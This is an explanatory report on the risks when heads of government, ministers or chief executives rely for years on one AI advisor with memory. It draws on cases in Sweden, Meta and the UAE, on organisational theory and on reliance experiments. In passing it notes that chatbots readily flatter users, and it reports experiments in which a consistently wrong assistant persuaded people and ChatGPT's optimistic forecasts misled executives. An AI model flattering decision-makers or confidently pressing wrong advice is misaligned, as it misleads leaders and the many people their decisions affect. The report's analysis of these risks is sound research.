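# Risks when senior decision-makers rely on one long-serving AI advisor

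## What a long-serving AI advisor is and which leaders use one

A long-serving AI advisor is an AI system that a senior decision-maker consults for months or years as their main source of AI advice, and that keeps memory from one conversation to the next. It is usually built on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce written answers, as are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The advisor supplies information, options or recommendations, and the leader makes the decisions.

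People worried about the influence of rulers' favourite advisors long before computers, but AI changes the risk. A human confidant serves one leader at a time, while one company can supply the same AI advisor to many leaders and change it for all of them overnight. Software that keeps notes on a leader can also tailor its answers to that leader more and more closely, which can make the advice more useful or only more pleasing to hear.

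Plenty of leaders who open a chatbot are not in this position. Four conditions have to hold together:

1. The user is a senior decision-maker: a head of government, a minister, a chief executive, or a body such as a cabinet or a company board.
2. One system supplies most of the AI advice that this person or body receives.
3. The system has memory, meaning stored notes, profiles or past conversations that software feeds back to the model when it answers.
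4. The use goes on for months or years.

All four conditions are matters of degree, and people could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. The condition about one main system concerns only AI advice, so a minister with a full private office can still meet it. The case becomes more serious if the AI advisor also starts to displace people.

Most of the risks particular to a long relationship with an AI advisor require both memory and prolonged use, and either can occur without the other. A chief executive who uses a chatbot daily for two years with its memory switched off may come to rely on it heavily, yet on the last day the model starts with no more information about the executive than it had on the first. If a new minister has used a system with memory for only a week, the system has stored hardly anything about the minister.

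An AI advisor also differs from a search tool and an automated decision system. A search tool finds documents for the reader to weigh, whereas an AI advisor does some of the weighing. The same product can do either job. "How much did Denmark spend on rail last year?" is a search, and "Should we spend more on rail?" asks for advice. An automated decision system, such as software that approves or rejects benefit claims, acts without a person choosing in each case. With an AI advisor, somebody can still formally refuse, but a leader who signs every recommendation unread has nearly automated the decisions in practice.

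Most politicians probably use AI only casually. *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (Min) gives several examples. Peter Kyle, as the UK's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts would suit a minister. Olle Thorell, a Social Democrat in Sweden's parliament, had ChatGPT draft 180 written questions to ministers, which is hardly advice. Graham Leadbitter, a Scottish politician, writes speeches with AI but chooses the subject and the evidence and checks the result. None of these uses makes the AI a long-serving advisor, though any of them could develop into that.

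### How an answer to a leader comes about

Five ingredients determine what a leader reads on the screen: the weights, the system prompt, the memory, the connected documents and the question.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds to any text. The provider, the company that trains the model, sets them through training. They are normally the same for every user of a given version, and they do not change during a leader's conversation with the model.

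The model receives a system prompt before the leader's first message. This prompt contains standing instructions from the operator, which is the office, firm or contractor that sets up the system. The instructions might specify a role, a response length, a tone, or topics to avoid, and many users never see them.

An AI advisor's memory of a user is text stored outside the model. During or after a conversation, software (often the model itself, following instructions) writes short notes about the user and saves them. When the user asks a new question, the software may insert a short profile that it includes every time, look for past passages close in meaning to the question, or do both. It has to select because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and years of conversation may exceed that limit. The software then adds the selected notes to the model's input as ordinary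 text.

The software runs a similar search over connected documents, such as briefing papers, budgets and emails, and adds the relevant excerpts. An agentic system, which carries out a chain of tasks towards a goal, may repeat this process many times, using the model's output to retrieve further documents before it produces an answer.

Last comes the question. The model then generates its answer piece by piece, each piece depending on everything before it. In symbols, if $w$ stands for the weights, $s$ for the system prompt, $m$ for the selected memory, $d$ for the document excerpts and $q$ for the question, the answer $a$ is a draw from a probability distribution:

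$$a \sim P_w(a \mid s, m, d, q)$$

The leader writes only $q$. If $m$ is empty, the leader gets the kind of answer that a stranger with the same question, documents and instructions would get. Because the answer is drawn at random, the same inputs can give different answers, so a single changed answer does not prove that memory caused the change. Testing this would require running the question several times with $m$ and several times without it.

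The phrase "the same advisor" is imprecise, because a provider can replace $w$ while keeping $m$, leaving the leader with a new model that works from the old model's notes. If the provider trains later models on the leader's conversations, traces of them may also persist in the weights, where no one can delete them as simply as a note.

### An invented example

A transport minister has a budget of 2,000 million, in whatever currency, and the finance ministry wants 4% of it back, which comes to 80 million. The minister asks the AI advisor where to cut. Besides the weights, the model has this to work with:

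| Part of the input | Who or what supplies it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The minister's office, as operator | Advise the minister. Keep to one page. Begin with a recommendation. |
| Memory | Notes that software saved from earlier conversations | Represents a rural seat. Rejected a cut to bus subsidies in the spring. Announced the rail upgrade personally and does not want it delayed. Prefers one recommendation to a list. |
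| Connected documents | The ministry's files | Road maintenance 900 million, rail upgrade 600 million, administration 380 million, rural bus subsidies 120 million. |
| Question | The minister | The finance ministry wants 4% off my budget. Where do I cut? |

The minister's same twelve-word message can get different answers depending on whether the memory row is included. Without it, a plausible answer starts with slowing the rail upgrade, then mentions trimming the bus subsidies or spreading the cut across all four budget lines. With it, the likely answer is shorter and recommends taking the 80 million from road maintenance, about 9% of that line.

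Leaving out the bus cut saves the minister ten minutes, and a good private secretary would have done the same. But the note records only that the minister refused the cut in the spring, not why. If the reason was a local election that has since passed, the note is out of date, and the minister can't tell from the one-page answer that the note affected it.

### Ulf Kristersson and the second opinion

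In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat, and that his colleagues also used AI in their everyday work. He said he turned to AI "quite often", if only for a second opinion, and gave examples of what he asked: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?"

Critics replied that Swedes had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT. Min reported that technology experts in Sweden had two more specific concerns. A government could act on a chatbot's wrong answers, and sensitive state information might end up in the training data for later models at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT and has its servers in the United States. Kristersson's press secretary, Tom Samuelsson, told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that nothing security-sensitive went into the chatbots and that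 the prime minister used them more as a sounding board.

That reply, if accepted, addresses the concern about secrets. It does little to address the complaint about who governs, since a sounding board can sway a decision without receiving classified information. But nothing Kristersson told the newspaper shows that a chatbot swayed any decision. A prime minister who asks whether to think the complete opposite is at least inviting disagreement, which is one of the better ways to use such a tool.

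Kristersson's is the best-known case of a head of government consulting chatbots, but on the available facts it does not meet the definition of using a long-serving advisor. He is plainly a senior decision-maker. He seems not to have had one main advisor, because he named two services, although he may have favoured one of them heavily. ChatGPT already offered memory at the time, but users can switch it off, and whether he had it on is unknown. How long he had used the services is also unknown, because "quite often" describes only frequency.

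### Mark Zuckerberg's "CEO agent"

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has been using what the company calls a "CEO agent". It gets him answers that he used to have to seek through several layers of staff, according to *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI* (Ottino and Uzzi, 2026), a commentary by two Northwestern University professors that draws on a Reuters investigation. The professors object that such agents remove useful disagreement along with the delay of going through staff.

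The Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), covered a much larger plan. At a retreat in January 2026, Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, under which AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. On the night of May 19, Zuckerberg pulled back. Meta laid off 10% of its employees the next day but called off planning for a further round in November. By then the staff were in revolt, and internal data suggested that AI agents were not delivering the hoped-for productivity gains.

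Ottino and Uzzi point out that the wider plan could have eliminated some layers of management. This matters because a chief executive can still call the staff an agent bypasses, but only if their layer still exists.

Zuckerberg is a senior decision-maker, and an agent built around the chief executive's job may well be his main AI advisor, though that is a guess. It is unclear how long he has used it and whether it stores a profile of him. Ottino and Uzzi warn about systems that learn from a user's earlier questions, prompts and assumptions, but their warning is general and does not describe how Meta's agent works. "Advisor" may also not be the right word, because retrieving answers sounds closer to what a very good search tool does. The agent is acting as an advisor if Zuckerberg asks it what to do, and not just what is happening in the company.

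### The United Arab Emirates

On paper, the United Arab Emirates has gone furthest. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system's tasks were to support decision-making, analyse the councils' decisions in real time, give technical advice and make the councils' policies more efficient.

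It is much harder to establish what the system has done since then. The Cabinet met to review twenty years of achievements in early January 2026, the month the system was due to become an advisory member. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet, reviews national achievements*, has a passage on AI. It covers the appointment of an AI minister in 2017 and a new Regulatory Intelligence Office, which applies AI to legislation, but contains nothing about a new advisory member.

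Two other sources describe the system as already operating. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's official topic page, *National Artificial Intelligence System*, describes it in the present tense as an advisory member of all the boards in question. *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, an April 2026 article in the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, reports that it has been deployed on federal boards since January. Neither source gives an example of a meeting the system took part in or a recommendation it made.

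Middle East AI News needs some care as a source, and it discloses that it uses AI in writing and editing. In an earlier article, the newsletter reported that the rollout followed a successful trial in Cabinet meetings and said the Cabinet's AI system had already made legislative work 70% faster. It tied this result to the Regulatory Intelligence Office, which the Cabinet had approved only in April 2025, about two months before the announcement. The 2026 article instead gives 70% as the upper limit of the speedup the Cabinet hoped to achieve.

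Firmer evidence dates from September 2, 2026, when the UAE Cabinet approved the launch of the Cabinet AI Advisor. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisors that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad, and make recommendations based on an approved set of sources. Sheikh Mohammed said that it would work with ministers 24 hours a day to follow up on decisions. The announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, does not specify whether the advisor is the National Artificial Intelligence System under a new name, an addition to it or a replacement, nor does it identify the model or the provider.

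At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with the support of agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor, for the sake of continuity and speed. This is close to automated decision-making, though how close is unclear from the official wording (a "governed framework"). In *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), published by the Emirati news site 24.ae, AI expert Sami Abdelnour insisted that people remain responsible for checking the inputs, weighing political and ethical considerations, and answering for the final decision. Members of a national experts programme gave the same assurance in Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026). One of them, Sultan Al Raeesi, added that AI's growing role in policymaking must come with clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability. They were all describing how the system should work,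 and they spoke within days of the launch, before anyone could have watched it in use for long.

The closest thing to a documented session comes from the emirate of Abu Dhabi, one level below the federal government. *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (The National, September 17, 2026) reported that the emirate's governing council had held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform, and that AI tools had "shaped discussion" of important public programmes. Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who chairs the council, approved the expansion of a liveability strategy and a nurseries project. It is unknown how much the AI tools contributed to either approval, or whether the platform is connected to the federal systems.

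The UAE meets the condition of seniority more fully than any other known case. It probably also meets the condition of one main advisor, if 32 specialised advisors under one name count as one system. That depends on whether they share a model, because 32 roles played by one model offer much less variety than 32 different models would. Some form of memory seems likely, because following up on Cabinet decisions around the clock requires a stored record of them, but nothing public indicates that profiles of the people who made those decisions are also kept. As for duration, the National Artificial Intelligence System would have served eleven months by December 2026 if it started on time, and the Cabinet AI Advisor has served three.

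A cabinet also differs from a single leader in that its members come and go. An AI advisor that serves a cabinet for ten years could outlast every minister, and a new minister would then be working with a system that has a longer record of the cabinet's business than any colleague has.

### What research exists on leaders themselves

There is almost no direct research on leaders who take advice from one AI system over years. No well-known study follows a head of government, minister or chief executive through such a relationship, although a government or company may have unpublished work. The public evidence on the three cases above consists of official announcements, journalism and commentary.

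Much of the gap exists because the technology is new. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and OpenAI began adding memory to it in 2024, so nobody could yet have completed a study covering three years of a leader's use of ChatGPT with memory. Researchers would also need the conversations themselves, and few offices would hand over a record of what their leader was unsure about.

The existing measurements come from other users and from tests of the models, and theory covers some of what has not been measured. The risks for leaders could be smaller or larger than those measured. A prime minister has civil servants, an opposition and a press corps who can catch bad advice, which ordinary chatbot users lack. But a prime minister is also busier than most people, harder to contradict, and used to acting on a one-page summary that somebody else prepared.

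## When advice becomes concentrated influence

A prime minister who signs a one-page recommendation has kept the right to decide, but whoever wrote the page may have made the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". In one of the paper's examples, a large company's shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

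An AI advisor normally has no formal authority, but it can have influence, meaning that a leader makes a decision they would not have made without its advice. Influence becomes concentrated when many important decisions depend in this way on one source.

### How the better informed come to decide

Aghion and Tirole explain the split by who holds the information. In their model, a boss and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical until someone investigates. At least one would be a disaster, so nobody wants to pick blindly. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, which depends on how much effort she puts in, and the subordinate learns it with probability $e$. If the boss knows the facts, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, since she expects to gain something from it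 and could easily pick worse on her own. Her expected payoff is

$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where $B$ is what she gains from her favourite project, $\alpha$ is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and $g_P(E)$ is the cost to her of investigating.

Suppose a minister looks into one question in five herself ($E = 0.2$) and her advisor finds the answer 95% of the time ($e = 0.95$). The advisor then in effect decides 76% of the questions, which is the probability $(1-E)e$ that a subordinate has real authority. If there is a 90% chance that both favour the same option ($\alpha = 0.9$), then in about eight of every hundred decisions the minister approves a proposal she would have replaced with another had she known the facts.

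She also has little reason to check. The boss in the model investigates up to the point where

$$(1-\alpha e)\,B = g_P'(E)$$

The left side is her gain from a slightly better chance of knowing the facts, and the right side is the extra effort this takes. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, raising $e$ from 0.5 to 0.95 shrinks the left side from $0.55B$ to about $0.15B$. In the model, checking is mostly a waste of a busy person's time when her advisor is well informed and has similar aims.

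But the boss in the model knows $\alpha$, while a leader with an AI advisor has to guess it. A leader who guesses too high will check too little and lose more than expected.

When a boss is overloaded or decisions are urgent, real authority shifts to subordinates while the boss keeps formal authority. Heads of government face plenty of both pressures. Dividing authority among several superiors has a similar effect, because each gets only part of the benefit of checking. A cabinet that shares one AI advisor, as the UAE's does, might therefore check it less carefully than a single minister would. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. A leader who waits for the AI advisor's recommendation before asking anyone else could likewise have little choice but to approve it.

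Formal authority still gives an uninformed boss some power. If a subordinate can prove which option would be disastrous, the boss can refuse to sign until she has seen the proof. This doesn't work when she can't verify the information and has to take a recommendation on trust.

In the model, human subordinates investigate less when the boss keeps overruling them, so she has a reason to hold back. An AI advisor does not get discouraged, and a minister can question it at length without making its later work worse. The model's main argument for leaving the subordinate alone mostly fails here, but its explanation of how the boss loses control still applies.

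### A ruler's single counsellor

In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli advised rulers to choose several wise men, let only them speak freely, question them about everything and then decide alone. He allowed that a prince without wisdom of his own would be well governed if he happened to hand all his affairs to a single very prudent man. But he warned that this would not last, because the man would soon take the prince's state from him.

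As a precaution, Machiavelli advised princes to study their counsellors' motives. He argues in an earlier chapter of *The Prince* that a minister who thinks more of his own interests than of the prince's can never be trustworthy, and that a prince should keep a good minister loyal with honours and riches.

Neither method works well on an AI advisor, which has no estate to enrich and no relatives to promote. A leader who watches it for signs of greed may see none, because the commercial and political interests belong to the provider and the operator, whom the leader may never meet. A favourite who ruined a prince usually gained from it, but an AI advisor could mislead a leader for years because of a flaw in its training that benefits nobody.

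### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on one AI advisor can be stated in five lines:

1. A leader's decisions affect many people.
2. A growing share of those decisions follows the AI advisor's advice.
3. The advice comes from one source.
4. The leader has trouble seeing that source's faults.
5. Therefore one fault can reach many decisions, and through them many people.

Leaders control less than premise 1 suggests. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions, so an advisor with complete influence over the president would control only those decisions. They do tend to be major ones, such as budgets, appointments and wars. An AI advisor could also increase the number of decisions a leader controls. Leaders delegate partly because they are overloaded, and a chief executive has less need to delegate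 with an agent, like Mark Zuckerberg's, that can answer questions that used to go through layers of staff. Control then moves from many subordinates to the chief executive, or to the agent if the chief executive merely approves what it proposes.

The word "growing" in Premise 2 can be questioned, since most evidence about how reliance develops comes from people who are not leaders. The word "follows" is also a problem because it includes decisions the leader would have made anyway. For example, if an AI advisor recommends renewing a ministry's fire insurance and the minister does so, the decision follows the advice, even though the minister would have renewed without it. Counting matches therefore exaggerates influence. A better measure is the number of decisions the advice changed, which requires a record of what the leader thought beforehand. The weaker premise that advice changes some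 share of decisions still holds, and that share need not be large to matter.

The obvious reply to premise 3 is that few leaders take advice from only one source. A minister also hears from officials, party colleagues, lobbyists and newspapers. This reply holds if those sources are independent of the AI advisor. If officials draft their briefings with the same model, the minister may get its view directly from the model and again from several people, and mistake the repetition for independent agreement. How often this happens in governments is unknown, but a ministry-wide software licence would be enough to make it possible.

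One objection to premise 4 is that leaders have always depended on experts whose mistakes they could not spot. An AI advisor is also in some ways easier to examine than a human one, because a tester can ask it the same question a thousand times with one detail changed. This objection is largely right, and it narrows the premise to the claim that the faults are hard for the leader to see, since a competent tester may well find them. Somebody still has to test the advisor with the leader's own memory notes and documents, and repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model.

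Questioning the advisor about its own biases is a poor safeguard against them. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026) summarises a talk by the finance professor Clifton Green on how language models forecast share prices. The models showed optimism, overconfidence and other biases common among human investors, even though they could explain these concepts. Careful instructions only modestly reduced their tendency to project past returns into the future.

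Even if all four premises are true, the leader won't necessarily make worse decisions. A single strength in the advisor also affects many decisions, and once someone finds a fault, one correction can fix it everywhere. If the argument is right, good and bad results will both come in larger batches. The danger depends mostly on whether anyone notices a fault before the decisions become hard to undo. For example, reopening a closed factory is harder than revising a bad forecast.

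### The executives who forecast Nvidia's share price

One experiment has tested premises 2 and 4 fairly directly, with nearly 300 managers and executives (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025, *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*). *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Each participant looked at a recent price chart for Nvidia, the chip company whose shares had soared with the AI boom, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Everyone then submitted a second forecast.

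| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | Up about $5.11 | Down about $2.20 |
| Accuracy after one month, compared with own first forecast | Worse | Better |
| Forecasts given with decimals, a sign of overconfidence | More common | Less common |

The two groups had started with similar expectations, so a single consultation produced a gap of about $7.31 between them. The executives who had consulted ChatGPT also became more precise but less accurate. This illustrates premise 4, because people who feel surer after taking bad advice have no reason to look for its faults.

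Parra-Moyano and his co-authors suggest that ChatGPT probably projected Nvidia's past rise forward, that its detailed answers impressed people, and that it lacked the wariness a person feels on seeing a price shoot up. They also suggest that members of the peer groups did not want to look gullible. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) supports the first explanation. It found that language models extend trends in individual shares too far, although such returns tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were too optimistic on average and their stated ranges too narrow, which is close to what happened to the executives.

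If that explanation is correct, the experiment also shows one fault affecting many people at once. The executives in the ChatGPT group each consulted ChatGPT separately and were not allowed to confer, yet their forecasts rose on average.

The result has serious limits as evidence about long-serving advisors. All the forecasts were for one share, Nvidia, and a sudden jump in its price could have made the optimistic ones right. The version of ChatGPT had no live market data. Each executive used it in one session, without memory, so the experiment measured only first impressions. The executives who got ChatGPT also lost the chance to talk with their peers, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. No group had both, even though the researchers recommend getting a first assessment from AI and then having a team debate it.

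The model also dated from 2025 at the latest, but later models had not eliminated the problem. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with three styles of question. They still found recurring reasoning failures, including financial misconceptions and errors carried over from one step to the next. That was in March 2026, and the models of late 2026 may well do better. Short-term share prices are also among the hardest things to predict, for people as well as machines.

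### One leader with one source, and one system with many leaders

Influence can become concentrated in two ways, which call for different safeguards. One leader may get most of their advice from a single source, as Machiavelli's unwise prince did, or one system may advise many leaders, each of whom also listens to other people. Leaders can reduce the first kind of concentration by consulting more sources, but they can do little about the second, and most would not know about it.

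Suppose the boards of 30 similar large companies each make 100 decisions a year, and each follows the same AI advisor in 20% of them. The advisor then steers 600 decisions, as many as a person who completely controlled six of the boards. That person would attract attention from regulators and journalists, and probably face lawsuits. The advisor's influence would go unnoticed, because each board could truthfully report that it goes its own way in 80% of its decisions.

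The comparison wrongly counts every decision that follows the advice as one the advice changed. If the boards would have done the same thing anyway in three-quarters of those cases, the advisor changes 5% of decisions, or 150, which is equivalent to fully controlling one and a half boards. Controlling six boards also gives more power than influencing the same number of decisions spread across many boards. Whoever controls six boards can push through a terrible idea, but a board that follows advice a fifth of the time can still reject one it recognizes. The 20% might consist largely of dull questions that board members didn't want to think about.

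A small influence over many boards can still push a whole industry in one direction, which control of six boards cannot. If a bank panic makes all 30 boards ask the same question in the same week, even a slight bias in the answer will have this effect. The provider can change that bias by changing one model, which takes much less work than bribing 30 boards.

The forms can also occur together, when the same system is the main advisor to many leaders. This is the worst case, and a successful product would tend to bring it about.

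### The case for one advisor

There are still good reasons to want a single advisor, and Machiavelli gives one. He thought several counsellors would do an unwise prince no good, since each would think of his own interests and the prince would be unable to reconcile them. He also thought that a ruler who keeps changing his mind as opinions vary falls into contempt. His example was the emperor Maximilian, who consulted nobody in advance, gave way to objections afterwards and undid one day what he had done the day before. An advisor that remembers why the government chose a policy, and what it rejected, could help a leader avoid much of this indecision. Human staff can also provide that continuity, but only until they resign.

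Candour is another reason. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his boss's does better to withhold information that would help her investigate, because a well-informed boss might overrule him. An AI advisor has no career to protect, so it lacks the usual reason for staying silent. It may still not tell leaders unwelcome things, given how readily chatbots flatter their users.

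There is some evidence from executive meetings that an AI advisor can be fast and useful. In *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves (2025) describe bringing ChatGPT into meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian maker of wool shoes with revenue of $85 million. They began in October 2023 and worked with the company for about a year, while it was outsourcing all its production, selling a sewing factory in Slovakia and entering the American market. Sometimes they gave ChatGPT the agenda beforehand and asked what the team should discuss. They also asked it questions during meetings, or took away the executives' questions and came back with answers.

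ChatGPT quickly estimated the cost of refurbishing the Slovak factory, accurately enough for the team to move on. It also wrote a press release that the company would otherwise have paid an agency to write. The researchers were surprised that the biggest benefit came from the delays its clumsiness caused, which made the executives stop and think. They had worked together for decades and could almost finish each other's sentences. The pauses helped most with the painful decision to close a plant that had stood at the company's headquarters for over 50 years.

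That finding weakens the case for a long-serving advisor. An interruption works because it is unfamiliar, and an AI advisor that has spent five years learning a team's habits would presumably interrupt those habits much less.

During the year at Giesswein, the executives got used to ChatGPT's long lists of points to consider and began to rely on the lists being complete. Before one announcement, ChatGPT omitted the possible legal implications and nobody else raised them, though Stadler and Reeves think the executives might normally have done so. The company found a solution afterwards. This is a single firm, and the researchers were judging their own intervention partly by interviewing the two brothers who run the business, but it is a rare observation of real executives growing used to an AI advisor.

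When the researchers simply passed on the agenda or the executives' questions, the team found ChatGPT's answers commonplace. The useful results came when a person with strategy experience, but no special knowledge of the company, guided the conversation. So Giesswein is better evidence for pairing an AI advisor with a human one than for replacing people with AI. The evidence is also old, because the model was GPT-4.

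The most important argument for a single AI advisor is that it may give better advice than the people it displaces. Stadler and Reeves cite an experiment by a Cambridge University team in which language models could outperform people at most tasks, including product design, cost control and market intelligence. AI has improved a great deal since then. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the best systems could perform at expert level across many professional fields, and that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete on their own had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

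It is less clear how much of this carries over to a leader's hardest choices. Stadler and Reeves point out that executives face shifting problems that nobody has framed for them, often with bad data. Nobody can judge whether an energy policy is right or wrong on the day a cabinet adopts it, either. But at least some of this probably carries over, and a leader who refuses good advice because it all comes from one place will make avoidable mistakes that harm other people.

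In Aghion and Tirole's formula, a leader loses almost nothing by approving recommendations unread if the advisor nearly always knows the answer and its recommendations nearly always suit the leader's aims (a high $\alpha$). People who favour a single AI advisor are counting on $\alpha$ being high and staying high. Critics can accept that it is high now and still doubt that the leader would notice if it fell. This doubt becomes more serious as the advice improves, because people stop checking after a long run of good advice.

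### Where experts rank the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in AI risk to compare 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts estimated the severity of harm only for risks they knew about, but all of them could name up to three risks from the whole list that concerned them most.

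None of the 24 categories specifically covers leaders and their AI advisors. "Loss of human agency" is probably the closest, since it covers people handing key decisions to AI systems and AI systems diminishing human control, but two others also overlap. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and several of the same colleagues also checked which of the risks large companies acknowledge in their public documents.

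| Risk | Rank by severity | Rank among top concerns | Acknowledged by the 100 largest companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human agency | Outside the top five | Outside the top five | 4% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 20th | 8th | 6% |
| Power centralization | 4th | 2nd | 0% |

So the experts were much more worried about AI concentrating power in the hands of those who own or control it than about people giving up decisions. They put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralization by 2030 at 18% without new precautions and 11% with pragmatic ones. A catastrophe here means something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to rights or democracy.

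The low ranking of lost agency is some evidence against treating it as an emergency, but not very strong evidence. Even assuming pragmatic precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues concede that their severity scale may suit sudden security disasters better than gradual social change, such as a slow transfer of decisions to AI advisors. They also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, which would inflate the numbers for all the risks. The case of one system advising many leaders also fits two categories, because the leaders lose agency while the provider gains power, so an expert who feared it could have counted it under either.

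The companies' silence is harder to interpret, because a company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it, and few boards would want to disclose that they rely on a chatbot. The only companies that acknowledged a loss of human agency were in the information sector, which includes the big software and internet firms.

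## How reliance grows over a long relationship

The argument against a single AI advisor was based on the assumption that a leader follows its advice in a growing share of decisions. This report calls that share the leader's reliance. A minister who gets 100 recommendations in a year and acts on 80 of them has a reliance of 80%, whatever she thinks of the advisor.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects the other party to act well. Reliance is behaviour, and it depends on things like workload as well as trust. A minister may distrust her AI advisor and still sign its recommendations because she has no time to do anything else.

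People can also trust an advisor without relying on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but the donation decisions did not differ between the groups.

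Overreliance means following advice one should have rejected, and underreliance means rejecting advice one should have followed. Suppose 10 of the advisor's 100 recommendations to the minister were bad. If she followed 9 of those and 71 of the 90 good ones, she over-relied 9 times and under-relied 19 times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that depends on whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The minister does badly by that standard, since she followed 90% of the bad advice and only 79% of the good.

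This count is easy in an experiment where the right answers are known, but very hard in a ministry. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect where there is no clear benchmark for a correct decision. A fair judge would also have to consider what the minister could have known at the time, because good advice sometimes turns out badly.

Decision-makers can also lose skills even if the advisor is never wrong. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes how a system may improve what a person and a machine achieve together while weakening what the person can do alone. A minister who has followed excellent advice for three years without comparing budgets herself may be unable to compare them when the system is down.

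### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. It produces errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. The executives at Giesswein seem to have made an error of omission when they overlooked the legal side of an announcement after ChatGPT had left it off its list.

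The most informative experiments on repeated use are very recent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants first answered 30 puzzles on topics such as physics and probability. Each then discussed five of the puzzles with an advisor, for up to five minutes per puzzle, and could change their answers. In some groups the AI assistant always argued for the right answer, and in others it always argued for the wrong one. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

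| How often the AI assistant persuaded people | Consistently right assistant | Consistently wrong assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, participants could not tell a good assistant from a terrible one. Their reliance tended to be high from the first conversations and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. A clean record still increased reliance, more so for AI assistants than for human advisors.

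Students in a trial run got only 47% of the two-option puzzles right, so taking advice was often sensible. Five short conversations are also very different from five years of working with an advisor. But the bottom row of the table may be closer to a leader's position than the top one, because a minister may wait years to learn whether an energy policy worked, and by then so much else has changed that the result is weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

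*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the effect of memory. Over five days, 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another group's received a profile based on a survey, and the third group's received neither. In all three groups, participants reported being more willing to take the model's advice as the days passed, and memory did not speed this up.

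At the end of the five-day experiment, participants judged the model's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, including some impossible ones. People whose model had memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than people whose model had none. They may have accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but that result came from an exploratory analysis. In this experiment, people became more receptive mostly through using the model, and memory added little. But five days is a short time for memory to become valuable, and a profile built over two years might have a different effect.

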